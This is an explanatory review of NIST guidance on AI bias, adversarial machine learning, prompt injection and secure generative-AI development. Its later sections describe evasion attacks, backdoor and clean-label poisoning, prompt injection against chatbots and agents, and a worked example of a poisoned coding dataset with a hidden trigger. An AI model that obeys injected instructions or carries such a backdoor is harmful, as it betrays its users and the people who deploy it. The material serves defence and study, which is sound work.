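# NIST's companion guidance on AI bias, adversarial machine learning, synthetic content and secure development

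## NIST's AI Resource Center and its report on bias

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). The framework has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). Because the framework is general, NIST supports it with more technical documents. It also runs a website, the AI Resource Center, where NIST offers such documents together with software tools and guidance on testing. Four of the technical publications deal with particular risks:

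- SP 1270 (March 2022), on bias;
- AI 100-2 (January 2024, new edition March 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, for which NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026;
- SP 800-218A (July 2024), on secure development of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code;
- AI 100-4 (November 2024), on tracing and detecting synthetic content.

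All of this guidance is voluntary. The bias report, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), states that it creates no legal requirement and no legal defence.

President Biden commissioned AI 100-4 and SP 800-218A through Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, after both had appeared. The older bias report came from a standards plan that NIST wrote under a Trump order of February 2019. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed a revised AI RMF as future work, without a date. The Resource Center's home page showed no revised version in September.

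On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so "SI" in a NIST document does not mean superhuman ability. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that older documents keep their wording. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition, so the definition may still change.

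### From the 2021 draft to the 2022 report

In statistics, bias is systematic error, such as a scale always reading two kilos too heavy, as opposed to random variation around the right weight. SP 1270 starts from that definition and argues that it leaves out much of what goes wrong when institutions use software to make decisions.

NIST published a first version of the report, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2021. For it, Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) reviewed 313 articles, books, reports and news items. They arranged their findings by the stages of a system's life: pre-design, design and development, and deployment. They chose this structure because tackling bias one application at a time does not scale, whereas every system passes through roughly the same stages.

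The report gave examples of bias at each stage. For pre-design, it described facial recognition systems that performed poorly on kinds of faces missing from their training data, a fault that the developers missed and outside researchers found. The design-stage example was GRADE, a model for screening applicants to a PhD programme. Its developers had no measure of a "good fit", so they used past admissions data, and the model learned to predict admissions officers' decisions instead of applicants' ability. For deployment, one example was ride-hailing software that charged more in low-income, non-white neighbourhoods.

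NIST extended the comment deadline from 5 August to 10 September 2021. In a comment that NIST later posted, the sociologist Mike Zajko objected that the draft took its definition of societal bias from a social psychology textbook. He said that the definition treated this bias as a by-product of human cognition, which is not how sociologists understand it. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, wanted NIST to name affected people and communities as key stakeholders at every stage.

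The final report of March 2022 is 86 pages, nearly three times as long as the draft. It keeps the life cycle and adds a fourth stage, test and evaluation, which runs continuously alongside the other three. The document is now organised by categories of bias rather than by stage, followed by three problem areas: datasets, testing and human factors. When NIST announced the change, it described computational sources of bias as highly important but not the full picture. The new definition of systemic bias refers to institutions, which partly addresses Zajko's point. However, the final report is harder to use for planning than the draft, which a project manager could compare with a schedule to see what to worry about in a given month.

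### Three kinds of bias in one hiring model

Schwartz and colleagues define systemic bias as the result of institutional procedures and practices that favour some social groups and disadvantage others. It can arise without intent, when a majority follows existing rules. Statistical and computational bias arises when a sample does not represent the population, or when data processing introduces systematic error, for example by fitting a model too closely to its training data. Human bias is systematic error in thinking caused by mental shortcuts. People are mostly unaware of these shortcuts, and the authors stress that knowing about them is not enough to control them.

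A single hiring model can contain all three kinds of bias. Suppose an employer wants to predict "employment suitability", which nobody can observe directly, so the developers use time in the previous job, hours lost and distance from home to the workplace as proxies. Distance may well predict who will quit over a long commute, but it also lowers the scores of people from certain neighbourhoods. Where housing or transport has long been divided along racial lines, the scores reflect that division. This is systemic bias, and it would be present even if all the data were correct.

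Next, the employer has performance records only for the people it hired. If few of them were over fifty, the model's estimates for older applicants rest on a small, unrepresentative sample, which is a statistical problem. Finally, a recruiter reads the score. She may defer to it because a number looks objective, or cite it when it supports a hunch and ignore it otherwise. Either way, human bias enters after the model has produced its score. More data on older workers would help with the statistical problem but not with the recruiter's bias.

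### Datasets, testing and people

Schwartz and colleagues begin their discussion of datasets with whether the data suits its purpose. Developers tend to use whatever data is available and adapt their question to fit it. One health model used past medical spending to predict future need, and it severely underestimated the needs of African Americans, who had had less access to care. Removing race or sex from the data does not fix this kind of problem, because a model can infer race from a postcode and sex from browsing history. They recommend checking for imbalance between groups and for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds inside every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined figures. They also want teams to document human choices, such as who labelled the data and how the team filled in missing values, since values may be missing more often for marginalised groups.

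Their second area is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The basic requirement is construct validity, meaning evidence that a system measures what its makers claim. The German broadcaster BR24 examined software that drew up personality profiles from job applicants' videos and found that scores rose when the applicant wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. Adjusting between groups would not make such a product valid, and the authors say that a system without a scientific basis should be rejected. For systems that pass, they recommend testing performance separately for each segment of the population. They then describe ways to intervene in the data before training, in the training process, or in the model's outputs.

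A team must also choose a fairness metric, and the metrics conflict. The report mentions the clash between calibration and balance without working it out, but the derivation is short. Take a hiring score between 0 and 1. It is calibrated if, in each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to be suitable, and so on for every score. The average score in a group then equals *p*, the share of that group who are suitable. Balance requires that suitable people receive the same average score *a* in every group, and unsuitable people the same average score *b*. Since a group's average is also *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, we get

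*p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and therefore *b*/(1 − *a*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side is the same for all groups. If half of one group and a fifth of another are suitable, the right side is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so no score can meet both conditions unless it predicts perfectly (*a* = 1, *b* = 0). Both conditions can also be met if the groups have equal shares of suitable people. In all other cases, somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept.

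The guidance on human factors mostly warns against relying on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the system's output, as many governance schemes do. Schwartz and colleagues call reliance on downstream professionals to police automated processes "not a viable approach". A physician, for example, knows medicine but usually had no part in building the model, so without strong procedural support she is poorly placed to catch its errors. The report favours impact assessments that an organisation repeats as the system changes, early consultation with the people it will affect, and design that starts from the setting where the system will be used. The "Diversity, Equity & Inclusion" subsection recommends development teams with varied backgrounds, on the grounds that developers from similar backgrounds make similar misjudgements. For governance, the report also recommends monitoring after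 release, a channel for appeals, and a specific person or team who answers for bias.

### The four-fifths rule and its blind spots

US courts distinguish disparate treatment, in which a person fares worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. One of the few numbers in the report, given in a footnote, comes from a rule of thumb for disparate impact in federal guidelines on employee selection. Enforcement agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

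Suppose an employer's model selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold. The model would have had to select 48 women to reach that threshold.

Courts have also looked at statistical significance, or whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. In this example, a standard test gives a probability of about 1% for a gap at least this large if men and women had equal chances. With 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is worse, at 0.67, yet chance would produce such a gap more than a third of the time. Large employers can face the opposite situation. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,700 of 10,000 women succeed, the ratio is a comfortable 0.95, but chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. Schwartz and colleagues found the federal appeals courts split on whether a plaintiff must show that a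 gap is large enough to matter in practice, as well as statistically significant.

The law also limits how employers can reduce bias. Most debiasing techniques use demographic information, so an employer who adjusts scores by sex to correct a disparate impact may commit disparate treatment. Federal enforcement policy has also changed since 2022. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, though his order left the statute in place.

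A ratio of 1.0 would not prove that the model is unbiased either. Suppose that 60 of the 100 men and 80 of the 100 women could do the job well, and that the model learned from the ratings of past managers who undervalued one capable woman in four. It selects 60 men and 60 women, giving a ratio of 1.0, but rejects 20 capable women. If the employer checks the model against more ratings from the same managers, it will look flawless because the check treats their prejudiced ratings as ground truth. GRADE had the same weakness, since its training data recorded what officers had decided.

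The ratio also leaves out people who never applied. Schwartz and colleagues describe an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach women. Over 20% more men than women saw it, because women are a valuable audience and cost more to advertise to. Women who missed the advertisement are not counted in any selection rate. The ratio can also miss disability discrimination, because the Americans with Disabilities Act protects individuals. A test can unlawfully screen out one applicant even where disabled people as a group score well.

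### ARIA, an attempt at measurement in use

Much of this comes to light only when people use a system. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme tests applications in realistic use. The agency's earlier evaluations had concentrated on accuracy, bias or discrete technical capabilities, as GovCIO Media & Research noted in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues described the pilot, ARIA 0.1, in a November 2025 report, AI 700-2. Kristen Greene and Patrick Hall, who co-wrote SP 1270, also worked on it.

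Five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST set three scenarios, TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder, and tested at three levels. Model testing checks an application's outputs directly, red teaming has people try to make it fail, and field testing has people use it much as ordinary customers would. Expert annotators marked up the dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires about their experience.

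NIST used measurement trees to combine them. Individual annotations and answers sit at the ends of the branches, each junction summarises what lies below it, and the top gives an overall result that a reader can trace back down. *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* (Fenwick & West) describes the trees as part of an instrument called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). NIST (2025) concluded that the method is transparent and customisable and "holds great promise".

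That claim is fair for a feasibility study, but seven applications cannot support a larger one. The pilot measured the validity of applications in general and did not focus specifically on unequal treatment of groups. Customisation also means that two evaluators could score the same application differently, because whoever builds the tree decides how much an annotator's verdict weighs against a tester's complaint. Still, ARIA collects evidence about what happens between a person and a system, which a selection rate does not include. NIST has continued the work and lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* dated 18 September 2026.

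### Missing thresholds and a rival meaning of bias

SP 1270 names dozens of biases and recommends that developers confirm before release that a system stays within "pre-specified limits", but it gives neither the limits nor a method for setting them. Reva Schwartz, the lead author, acknowledged this after publication, telling FedScoop that NIST would keep looking for governance practices "that can eventually become a standard".

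NIST's defence is that acceptable bias depends on context. A disparity that is harmless in film recommendations may be intolerable in parole decisions, and the conflict between calibration and balance shows that no single metric could serve everywhere. This seems right as an argument against a universal number, but it is a weaker excuse for the shortage of procedure. Without naming a figure, NIST could have set out steps for an organisation to choose a metric, fix a limit in advance, record its reasons and decide who may waive the limit. The four-fifths rule also suggests that a rough number can be useful within one well-defined field, provided nobody treats it as proof of fairness.

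The word "bias" has acquired a second official sense. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on federal purchases of AI, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under it, agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. Bias in this sense is a slant in what a chatbot tells its user, whereas in SP 1270 it mainly means systematic error or disadvantage, often in decisions about people, whether or not anyone intended it. The two senses could coexist, since a hiring model may be unfair without expressing an opinion, but they conflict over systemic bias. The order treats building concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias into AI as ideological, while Schwartz and colleagues use institutional racism and implicit bias as standard examples of what developers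 should look for.

The conflict has not changed the text of SP 1270 so far, and its subsection on diversity is still there. The Action Plan's instruction names the AI RMF, not SP 1270. NIST's catalogue listed the report, by Schwartz and colleagues, in May 2026 with no notice of revision or withdrawal, and its citation record was still available in July. However, the Resource Center's home page did not feature the report in September 2026. The technical reports displayed there were the ARIA pilot, a plan for international standards work and a draft on secure software.

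## The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

While SP 1270 mostly concerns unintended failures, AI 100-2 covers adversarial machine learning (AML), the study of attacks that exploit how systems learn from data, and of defences against them. In the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues leave ordinary hacking to older security taxonomies. Their scope includes putting stickers on a road sign so that a car's camera misreads it, but not stealing the password to a cloud server. They wanted a shared vocabulary because machine learning researchers and security staff often use different terms.

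### Five facts about an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by five things:

- the type of system, which is either predictive (it classifies or forecasts) or generative;
- the stage of the life cycle, mainly training or deployment;
- the attacker's goal, which may be to stop others from using the system (availability), to make it produce the results the attacker wants (integrity) or to extract restricted information (privacy), and with generative AI also to get round the owner's restrictions (misuse);
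- the attacker's capabilities, such as control over training data, the model or its source code, or merely the ability to send it queries;
- the attacker's knowledge, from full knowledge of the system (white-box) to little or none (black-box), with grey-box cases in between.

The road-sign attack targets a predictive system at deployment and violates its integrity. The attacker controls what the camera captures and, in the original research, also knew the model's internals, which made the attack white-box. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a lot, but researchers study them to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

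The classification also helps in choosing defences. A limit on queries may slow an attacker who can only use a model through its public interface, but it does nothing against one who has downloaded the model.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished model. Let *f*(*x*) be the class that the model assigns to input *x*, and let *e* be the largest change the attacker can make to any part of it. The attacker looks for a change *d*, no larger than *e*, such that

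*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

Attackers on image classifiers usually keep *e* small so that a person notices nothing.

A classifier might multiply three inputs by the weights (2, −1, 3), add up the results and answer "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.2, 0.1, −0.05), the score is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.15, so the answer is yes. An attacker who can change each input by 0.05 lowers the first and third, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. The input becomes (0.15, 0.15, −0.10) and the score becomes 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15, so the answer changes to no.

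The score fell by *e* times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.05 × 6 = 0.30. An image can have hundreds of thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues' Fast Gradient Sign Method applies the same idea to neural networks. It replaces the weights with the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each input.

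An attacker who cannot see inside the model can query it repeatedly, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target.

Criminals often use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

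Defences have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, three approaches have held up: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification.

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and add them to the training data with the correct labels. Training on stronger attacks makes the model more resistant. However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

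Randomized smoothing runs the model on many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. This mathematically guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but only for small changes to the input. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each input value leaves about 79% of the copies with a positive score. The guarantee then covers any change with a Euclidean length below about 0.04. The attack had a length of 0.087, so the guarantee does not cover it. More noise can widen the guarantee for some models, but it also obscures information they need to classify correctly.

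Formal verification proves that no change within a given limit can alter a network's answer, but the methods scale badly to large networks.

All three approaches involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, possibly because models rely on patterns that predict well but humans do not perceive. A model that ignores those patterns is harder to fool but has less information to work with. Robustness can also conflict with fairness, so a team that hardens a hiring model should repeat the group-by-group tests that SP 1270 recommends.

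### Poisoning and the supply chain

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. Availability poisoning degrades the model's performance overall, while targeted poisoning changes its outputs for a few chosen inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the model works normally unless an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues showed this in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class.

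In clean-label poisoning, attackers supply training examples but do not control their labels. For example, an attacker might submit a file to a malware database, where antivirus software labels it.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over training. The cases they document are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016; large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter; and an incident at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new data after release.

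Generative AI gives attackers another opportunity, because developers train large models on material from across the web. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace their content. Publishers can counter this by releasing cryptographic hashes, which let downloaders check that the files have not changed. A hash does not help if the material was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash.

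Availability poisoning usually causes a large drop in performance, but backdoors are much harder to find. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Suppose a face recognition system learns to associate sunglasses with one employee. An attacker may have planted the link, or the employee may wear sunglasses in all her photographs.

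In a supply-chain attack, the attacker offers a malicious model or component for others to build on. A backdoor in a model can survive fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) and even safety training by the next developer. Scanning files for known software flaws will not find a backdoor in a model's learned parameters. Besides better detection, NIST's taxonomy suggests treating models as untrusted components and limiting the harm their outputs can do.

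### Privacy attacks and differential privacy

A trained model can reveal information about its training data. In data reconstruction, an attacker recovers the content of individual records. Property inference reveals facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of people with a sensitive characteristic. Model extraction targets the model's design or parameters, often to prepare for a white-box attack.

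In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine only whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be damaging if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. One simple method, which is also among the most efficient, relies on the tendency of models to make smaller errors on records they trained on. The attacker guesses that a record was in the data if the model's error on it is below the average training error.

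Differential privacy limits what such attacks can achieve. Let *M* be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

In other words, one person's record can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who starts with even odds on whether somebody is in the data can never be more than 52.5% sure. With ε = 1, the limit is 73%. A looser version allows a small probability of accidental leakage, set by a second parameter, δ.

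Developers usually obtain this guarantee by adding noise during training, which reduces accuracy, so they often choose a large ε. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census release, with ε = 19.61. In the formula above, that allows a factor of more than 300 million, which guarantees almost nothing. The actual protection may be much better, because the theory assumes the worst case.

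NIST's taxonomy recommends privacy audits, in which a developer plants artificial records in the training data and then tries to detect them through the model. An audit can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but a failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail. Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. Researchers have also reported poor results when using it against property inference.

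### Prompt injection and the index

For generative AI, the taxonomy separates attacks by how the attacker reaches the system. In direct prompting attacks the attacker is the user, whereas in indirect prompt injection the attacker controls a document, web page or other resource that the system reads while working for someone else, who may never see the malicious text. Many of these attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through a single channel and has no reliable way to keep them apart.

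The 2025 edition gives each class of attack an identifier. NISTAML.01, .02 and .03 cover violations of availability, integrity and privacy, .04 covers misuse, and .05 covers the supply chain. Prompt injection, NISTAML.018, appears under each of the first four, which are the attacker's goals. If a shop's chatbot can look up and change orders, an attacker could use prompt injection to tie up its computing capacity (.01), make it alter an order (.02), obtain its confidential instructions (.03) or have it write something its owner prohibits (.04). A security team should therefore record the goal's number as well as .018, which identifies the method but not the harm.

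In conference slides, Vassilev said that the index would help companies build products that check compliance, but its numbering is untidy for that purpose. Prompt injection has one number for four goals, while model poisoning has three (.011, .026 and .051), depending on whether it affects availability, integrity or the supply chain. The index lists .018 as "prompt injection", but the chapter uses it for all direct prompting attacks, which include direct prompt injection. Vassilev, the lead author, uses the number differently in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), where .018 identifies misuse violations. Since June 2025, NIST's catalogue entry for Vassilev and colleagues has also carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index.

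Developers can train a model to resist prompting attacks, test it before release, screen its inputs and outputs, and monitor its use, but none of these defenses is dependable. A model that screens another model's inputs can itself be attacked, and may fail on the same cases as the model it protects. Vassilev and colleagues concluded that current models remained "highly vulnerable", and advised designers to assume that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. In the shop, that would mean giving the chatbot access only to the orders of the customer it is serving.

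### From NISTIR 8269 to SP 2400-102

The taxonomy began as NISTIR 8269, a draft that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published in October 2019 and never finalized. A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), replaced it on 8 March 2023, and NIST took comments until the end of September. The first final edition, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), came out in January 2024, although it is numbered AI 100-2 E2023.

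For the March 2025 edition, NIST restructured the part on generative AI and added the index. The edition also has a section on agents, systems in which a language model takes actions step by step and uses the results to decide what to do next. That section is less than a page long, even though an agent that reads untrusted material and can act on it can do its user far more harm than a wrong answer would. Vassilev has since cited a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on agents had a nearly perfect success rate.

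The November 2026 draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102 E2026), by Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and Davies, makes agents its focus. NIST has added an index of attacks on agents, separate from the general one, and is taking comments until 18 December. The report has moved from the AI 100 series to NIST's Special Publications and now refers to "SI systems". It keeps the earlier statement of purpose almost word for word. Hyrum Anderson, who co-authored both final editions, is no longer an author. The 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

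### A proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems instead of taking a "one and done" approach to security. The proof is in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

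Suppose an organisation has a policy that forbids certain prompts. It enforces the policy with a checker, a finite system of rules and programs that can verify proofs of statements about those prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.

For a large number *n*, there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits" must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

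Suppose the checker could prove it for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program would be short, since only the number *n* varies, and writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. Yet it would output a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never prove the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

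Real models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for this case and points out that no organisation has the resources to test every prompt that fits.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST likewise says in its announcement that there is always a way past the rules. The theorem does not imply this. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about program length, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A rule that rejects every prompt is finite, and no attack gets past it. Such a rule is useless, but it shows that a proof of impossibility would also have to require the system to answer legitimate requests, and Vassilev's proofs do not use that requirement. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many successful attacks exist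 or how hard they are to find.

Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the proof. He recommends that red teams keep looking for new attacks, that developers update guardrails against what they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Updates can help because a prompt that beat the old guardrails may fail against the new ones. He aims to make attacks require more resources than attackers have, but offers no way to measure what an attack requires. The best support for this advice is the long list of defences that looked sound until somebody designed an attack for them, and the ambiguity of human language, which gives attackers endless ways to disguise a request.

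### No ranking of risks

AI 100-2 does not rank the risks of the attacks it lists, so a security manager with a small budget may not know which to deal with first. Vassilev and colleagues also make no recommendation on risk tolerance because they consider it "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases".

As with the missing thresholds in SP 1270, dependence on context is a good reason not to set a general limit, but a weaker reason for not ranking the attacks at all. NIST could have marked which attacks criminals have used and which only researchers have demonstrated, since the taxonomy already contains much of the evidence. For example, it reports fraudsters wearing masks and phishers blurring images, but describes several evasions of commercial malware detectors as demonstrations that led to no attacks in the wild. A column for this in the index would need regular updating,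 but NIST already revises the taxonomy every year or two.

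## Secure development practices for generative AI

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) covers what developers can do while building a model. It extends the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's general list of practices for producing software with fewer security flaws. It gives every task a priority, whereas AI 100-2 describes attacks without ranking them. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by making it easier for non-experts to build chemical weapons. The text still uses this definition from Executive Order 14110, although the order is no longer in force.

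### An extension of the SSDF

NIST calls this kind of extension a Community Profile. Booth and colleagues say nobody should use theirs without SSDF version 1.1, which NIST published in February 2022. The profile repeats the SSDF's tasks but omits the examples of how to carry them out. For ten of the 48 tasks, the column for AI-specific advice contains only the words "No additions to SSDF 1.1". To learn how to secure programmers' computers (task PO.5.2), a developer has to consult the SSDF, which suggests measures such as multi-factor authentication.

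Of the 48 tasks, 42 come from the SSDF and six are new. They fall into four groups:

- Prepare the organization (PO) covers security requirements, staff roles, training, tools and the environments where developers work. A new task, PO.5.3, asks for continuous monitoring of those environments.
- Protect the software (PS) covers access to code, and now also to data and model weights, as well as records of where each component came from.
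- Produce well-secured software (PW) runs from threat modelling through coding and testing to safe default settings. It includes the new practice PW.3, on checking data.
- Respond to vulnerabilities (RV) covers finding flaws after release, fixing them and tracing their causes. Task RV.2.2 asks developers to decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

NIST also reworded a few existing tasks. Under PW.2.1 in the SSDF, an organisation can have its software design reviewed by an independent person, by automated checks or by both, but the profile's version calls for both.

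### How to read a row

Each row of the profile's table covers one task. PS.1.3, for example, is the third task under the first practice in the "protect" group. The task is for developers to protect model weights and configuration settings from unauthorised access and changes, and it has high priority.

The next column holds the advice specific to AI. Each item is marked R for a recommendation, which an organisation should follow, C for a consideration, which it should think about, or N for a note, which only adds information. PS.1.3 has four recommendations, so a contract can refer to the last as PS.1.3.R4. A final column points to related parts of the AI RMF, AI 100-2 and a list by OWASP, a software security organisation, of the ten main vulnerabilities in language model applications.

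The priority ratings are of limited help in narrowing the work. Booth and colleagues rate 21 tasks high, 22 medium and only five low, so a small team that starts with the high-priority tasks still faces nearly half the list. They describe the ratings as a starting point, expect organisations to set their own, and allow them to adapt or omit individual recommendations.

### Model weights and training data

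Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Under PS.1.1, developers should store weights as securely as source code and permit only indirect access to them, for instance through a service that runs the model without releasing the file. They should also consider preventing all human access. Under PS.1.3, they should keep weights apart from training data and monitor them continuously for tampering. For closed models, they should also watch for leaks.

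PS.1.3.R4 lists further protections: encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. These vary widely in cost and inconvenience, but Booth and colleagues say only that the choice should be proportionate to risk. They don't describe which attackers each measure would stop, so a company worried about a careless employee gets the same list as one worried about a foreign intelligence service.

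For data, PS.1.2 asks developers to prevent unauthorised access and changes to everything they use for training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). That protects data already in the developer's hands. Practice PW.3 deals with data that may have been bad on arrival, and it has three tasks:

- PW.3.1 (high priority) asks developers to look for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before they use the data.
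- PW.3.2 (medium) asks them to track where the data came from and to document which data has no known origin.
- PW.3.3 (medium) asks them to include adversarial examples in training and testing, with controls on how they use them.

### Producers and acquirers

Booth and colleagues wrote their guidance for model producers, companies that build systems on those models, and organisations that acquire the systems. For example, a hospital might buy an appointments chatbot from a software firm that built it on an AI laboratory's model. The laboratory is responsible for most of the tasks, including those on model weights and training data. The software firm checks the model before using it (PW.4.4) and writes code to validate the model's inputs and outputs (PW.5.1). If the firm also fine-tunes the model, PW.3, which covers checking the integrity of data before use, applies too.

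The hospital can use the task numbers to write its security requirements into the contract. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that assigns each task to one party and states how that party will attest to completing it. However, an attestation is still the supplier's own claim, and the hospital may not learn much about the training data because disclosing where it came from is only a consideration (PS.3.2.C1).

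### What the profile leaves out

The profile covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying and operating the finished system, or most data governance. It addresses only cybersecurity and refers readers to other sources, including SP 1270, for privacy, intellectual property and bias.

These boundaries are not exact. PW.3.1 includes checking data for bias, and RV.1.1 recommends logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, which for a released model means monitoring it in operation. A developer who publishes the model's weights cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers.

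The profile suggests a "human in the loop" for examining data, some security checks and significant security decisions, although SP 1270 warns about relying on one. Relying on a person is more reasonable when a security specialist examines a dataset before training than when somebody sees only the model's answer, but even the specialist will miss some problems.

### A tampered dataset

A company might fine-tune an openly available model to make a coding assistant, using a public dataset of 50,000 programming questions and answers. Somebody has altered 50 of the answers so that the code omits a security check when a question mentions a certain payment library.

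Under PW.4.4, the company should verify the integrity and origin of any dataset it acquires, which gives it its first chance to notice the tampering. If the attacker changed a copy on a download site, the file will not match the publisher's hash, and the company can reject it. The failed comparison leaves a record. Booth and colleagues list attestations of a dataset's integrity and provenance among their examples of the evidence that development tools should produce (PO.3.3). But if the attacker got the answers into the publisher's own copy, the dataset will pass this check.

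Task PW.3.1 should then catch the problem. Its suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking. If the attacker pasted the same faulty lines into all 50 answers, a search for near-duplicates would probably find them, and the company could keep the search results and a list of the answers it removed. These methods would have much less to detect if the attacker worded each answer differently and the code ran correctly apart from the missing check.

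Human review helps only a little at this scale. A specialist who reads 500 answers at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 50 altered ones. She would have to read about 2,900 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and she would still have to notice what was missing from it.

PW.3.2 would not stop the attack either. A company following it might record that it does not know who wrote certain answers, but Booth and colleagues accept that the origin of data is often unknown and do not tell developers to discard data for that reason.

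After training, NIST recommends that the company scan the model for backdoors (PW.7.2) and test it (PW.8.2). Tests that never mention the payment library will not trigger the bad behaviour. AI 100-2 reports that backdoors are hard to find, so scanning is also less dependable than the recommendation makes it sound.

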